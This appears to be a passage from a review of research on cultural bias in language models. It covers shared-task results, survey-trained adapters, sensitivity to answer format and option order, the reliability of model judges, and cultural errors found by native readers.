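| Basque Country | 93.2 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 91.1 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Japan | 89.0 | 54.0 | 66.4 |
| Morocco | 84.9 | 43.4 | 31.2 |

Multiple choice makes the model look more accurate and more even-handed. Its score for Morocco is 12.5 points below its score for France on multiple choice, 24 points below on short answers in English and 47 points below on short answers in the local languages. Some of the difference between formats comes from scoring, because a short answer had to match one that local people had given. When one team had people check Persian answers, they rated accuracy 18 points higher than the automatic scoring did.

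The winning short-answer system combined retrieval with GPT-5.2 but averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. It scored higher than GPT-4.1 in Basque (56.4% against 46.0%) and Irish (48.8% against 41.0%) but lower in Singaporean Tamil (51.0% against 65.2%). A system in which several models debated the answer averaged 55.1%. On multiple choice, the best team scored 94.8%, only about two points above GPT-4.1. The teams used different models as well as different methods, so these rankings don't measure the effect of retrieval or debate alone.

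Another team found that retrieval helped with questions about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes hurt performance on those about Britain and the United States. But retrieval doesn't remove the disadvantage of poorly documented cultures. In *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7*, Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026) gave Qwen3-14B retrieved passages, with more weight on those that mentioned the right region. Accuracy was still low with this method for Amharic, Hausa and Sundanese. They report no scores for the same model without retrieval, so it's unclear how much retrieval helped.

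The contest also gives a reason to distrust high scores on older benchmarks. BLEnD has been public since 2024, and some teams scored 100% on the original Chinese questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect developers trained newer models on it, so their main results, including those above, use only the newly collected data.

A debiasing method can also improve scores on one test format but not the other. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), activation steering on Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters produced average gains of less than half a point, and gains on multiple choice did not predict gains on short answers. Telling the model where the user lived tended to raise multiple-choice scores but often lowered short-answer scores. When asked for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan, a model named a pastry with the plain prompt and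 wrote a full sentence recommending pakhlava with the cultural prompt. The full sentence was more likely to fail the automatic check, but many users would prefer it.

The study of transfer between Arab countries had the same problem, with large gains on multiple choice and small ones on completing a sentence.

### Training on surveys and on everyday situations

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on survey answers changes a model's behaviour on other tasks. They trained separate adapters for ten cultures on answers from the World Values Survey, then tested them on spotting offensive text in each culture's language and on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge.

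Survey training did not help the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B detect offensive text. Its average F1 score was 30.0 before training and 29.6 after. The share of unusable responses fell from 21% to 11%, so the model got better at following instructions but not at the task. Its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 42.8, although the paper's text describes the change as an improvement.

The researchers then added two kinds of descriptive text: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and NormAd's short stories about acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. To measure whether the adapters remained distinct, they used

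D = (1/n) Σ M_ii / max_j M_ji, summed over the n cultures i.

M_ji is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's test. If the Korean adapter scores 40 on the Korean test and the best adapter, say the Turkish one, scores 50, Korea contributes 40/50 = 0.8 to D. D is 1 if no adapter scores higher on a culture's test than that culture's own adapter.

| Model | Training data | Distinctiveness (D) | Offensive text (F1) | MMLU (F1) |
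|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | All three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
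| Qwen 2.5 7B | Survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Survey and Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | All three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues report that narratives consistently make the adapters more distinct, but only combining survey answers with NormAd did so in all three models. The gain in spotting offensive text was large only for Llama. NormAd probably helps because it shows how a value such as respect applies in a particular situation, like greeting an older relative, whereas a survey answer records only how important people say the value is.

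The distinctiveness score, D, is seriously flawed because ten identical adapters would all tie for the best score on every test, giving a perfect D of 1. Qwen's high D scores may therefore mean that its adapters barely differ. Narratives without survey answers also produced very low MMLU scores, down to 8.1 for Gemma. Random guessing among four options would score about 25, so Gemma was probably failing to give usable answers rather than forgetting academic facts.

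Neither task required a model to write anything for a user, so these results say little about advice or stories.

### When the format changes the answer

Even within one kind of test, irrelevant details such as the letter assigned to an answer can change the result. DiSCo rotates its options, so if the letters had no effect on a model's choices, it would pick each letter 25% of the time. With no cultural cue in the prompt, GPT-5.4 Nano picked C 30% of the time and D 20%. Averaging over the rotations largely cancels this effect, but a test that used a single order would include it in the measured preference.

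The order of information in the prompt also affects which culture a model chooses. When Arora and colleagues listed a fact about each option, all six models favoured the option whose fact came first. The five models other than GPT-5.4 Nano chose it between 28% and 35% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same culture in all four orders for 69% of items, but GPT-5.4 Nano did so for only 36%. In systems that use retrieval, the order of the search results could therefore affect what a model recommends.

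Survey results are similarly fragile. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 opinion questions to five large models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of the text of the answer, often shifted a model's answers on a 0 to 1 scale by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's values to another's because the questionnaire's format changed.

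The answer options can even create or remove an apparent bias. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question. But GPT-4o's neutral answers don't prove that it has no leanings, because it may have learned that neutrality is the proper response to such a question. Forced choice is also closer to some everyday uses, such as when someone asks for one dinner idea and the model has to pick a cuisine.

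### When a language model is the judge

Open-ended answers avoid the problems of fixed options, but they need grading. Most researchers use another language model for this because human graders are slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues did this for CARE, citing a 0.93 correlation between GPT-4o's scores and those of native speakers.

This figure supports using GPT-4o to tell good answers from bad ones on CARE's questions, where it also sees a human-written reference answer. It doesn't establish that GPT-4o could do this for other cultures or without a reference, or that it can reliably measure small improvements. Answers to CARE's questions range from very poor to excellent, and a judge can get that broad order right while making errors larger than the 0.2 or 0.3 points that tuning sometimes added.

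A model judge's scores can correlate strongly with a human's and still be much higher. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator on 1,238 answers. On one of four criteria, the correlation was 0.88, but Gemini's average score was twice the human's (1.56 against 0.77). On two others, the correlations were below 0.3, and Gemini averaged 0.57 and 0.51 while the human averaged 0.05.

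*CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that judges were more lenient towards the strongest models, which can skew comparisons in a way that equal leniency would not. Two judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, yet both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected answers from GPT-5.5. Stronger models may be better at making wrong answers sound right, which would exaggerate their lead.

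Judges can also be too strict. In the study of everyday advice in 75 countries, Arif and colleagues had people check whether answers matched the documented custom. The two judges agreed with these people on about 86% of labels but approved only 49% of the answers, compared with the 59% that people approved.

Language models seem to judge answers best when they have a clear standard to apply. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) measured how closely five models agreed with three people about answers to cultural questions. On the quality of the answer, the models agreed with the people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other. On two more subjective criteria, the figures were 58% and 66%.

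*Jury Duty* (2026) argues that a model judge's agreement with "humans" is uninformative unless researchers specify which humans, and that the judge's cultural leanings can spread when developers use its scores for training. Guo and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing GPT-4o with native speakers.

### What local readers notice

The most direct evidence about everyday use comes from people who read whole answers. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and language errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. In one answer, a character in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. In another, jasmine gives an Indonesian city a pleasant smell, although many Indonesians associate the scent with funerals.

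The readers found an average of 2.26 errors per answer, of which 0.60 were serious. Nearly half were what the researchers call "thick" errors, which depend more on associations, context or tone than on facts someone could look up. A multiple-choice test would miss most of these. For example, Bangladesh has coffee shops, so a model could answer every relevant factual question correctly and still write a scene that is wrong for the setting.

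With the addition of errors that two AI judges found and people confirmed, English answers averaged 4.4 errors for the United States, 5.4 for Bangladesh, 6.0 for Indonesia and 6.7 for South Korea. Bengali answers averaged 11.6, many of them simply language mistakes. Recent models therefore still serve American readers better in free writing, but some of these errors, such as misjudging the scent of jasmine, don't make a story more Western and so don't reflect a preference for dominant cultures.

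Current models are poor at finding such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge, found 55% of the confirmed errors, and only 46% of the passages it marked contained one. GPT-5.5 did about as well, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked fewer passages and found 36%. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people spotted. Judges did better on thick errors when the prompt described the error types and gave examples.

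Model judges also vary in how closely their ratings match those of particular communities. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared several models' ratings of AI-generated illustrated stories with those of people from five African communities. Some models, including GPT-5.5, matched Hausa readers fairly well, but no model's ratings had a statistically significant correlation with those of AmaXhosa readers. A developer who relied on a model to check stories for Xhosa speakers would have little idea whether the stories had improved.

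JuICE measures errors in existing models but doesn't test any way to reduce them. It also uses single requests, so it can't show whether a model that starts with appropriate local details returns to its default later in a conversation.

### Which results come only from small models

Researchers have tested the following remedies for cultural bias only on models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters:

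- CoCoA, which trains preferences to depend on context, and the versions of BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn adapted for comparison with it
- DITTO with 12 examples from one Arab country
- Zhyper, which produces an adapter from a description of a country
- adapters trained on survey answers and narratives

CARE's tuning experiments mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, although some were as small as 1.5 billion or as large as 14 billion. CultureRL, which rewards answers that match national surveys, used a model with only 3 billion. By contrast, researchers have tried prompting, debate and retrieval on large commercial models, preference tuning on survey answers at 70 billion parameters, and activation steering at 72 billion.

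Gains on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Small models often lose points by mishandling the format or giving unusable answers, and training can fix that without reducing cultural bias. Larger models make fewer such mistakes and start with more knowledge, so there is less for the same training to improve. However, larger models could benefit more if tuning works best when a model already has the relevant knowledge.

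Further training on Japanese text, at least, helped a larger model as well as the small ones. It raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score on CARE's Japanese questions from 5.82 to 7.30 out of 10. Without this training, GPT-4o scored 8.27 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.45.
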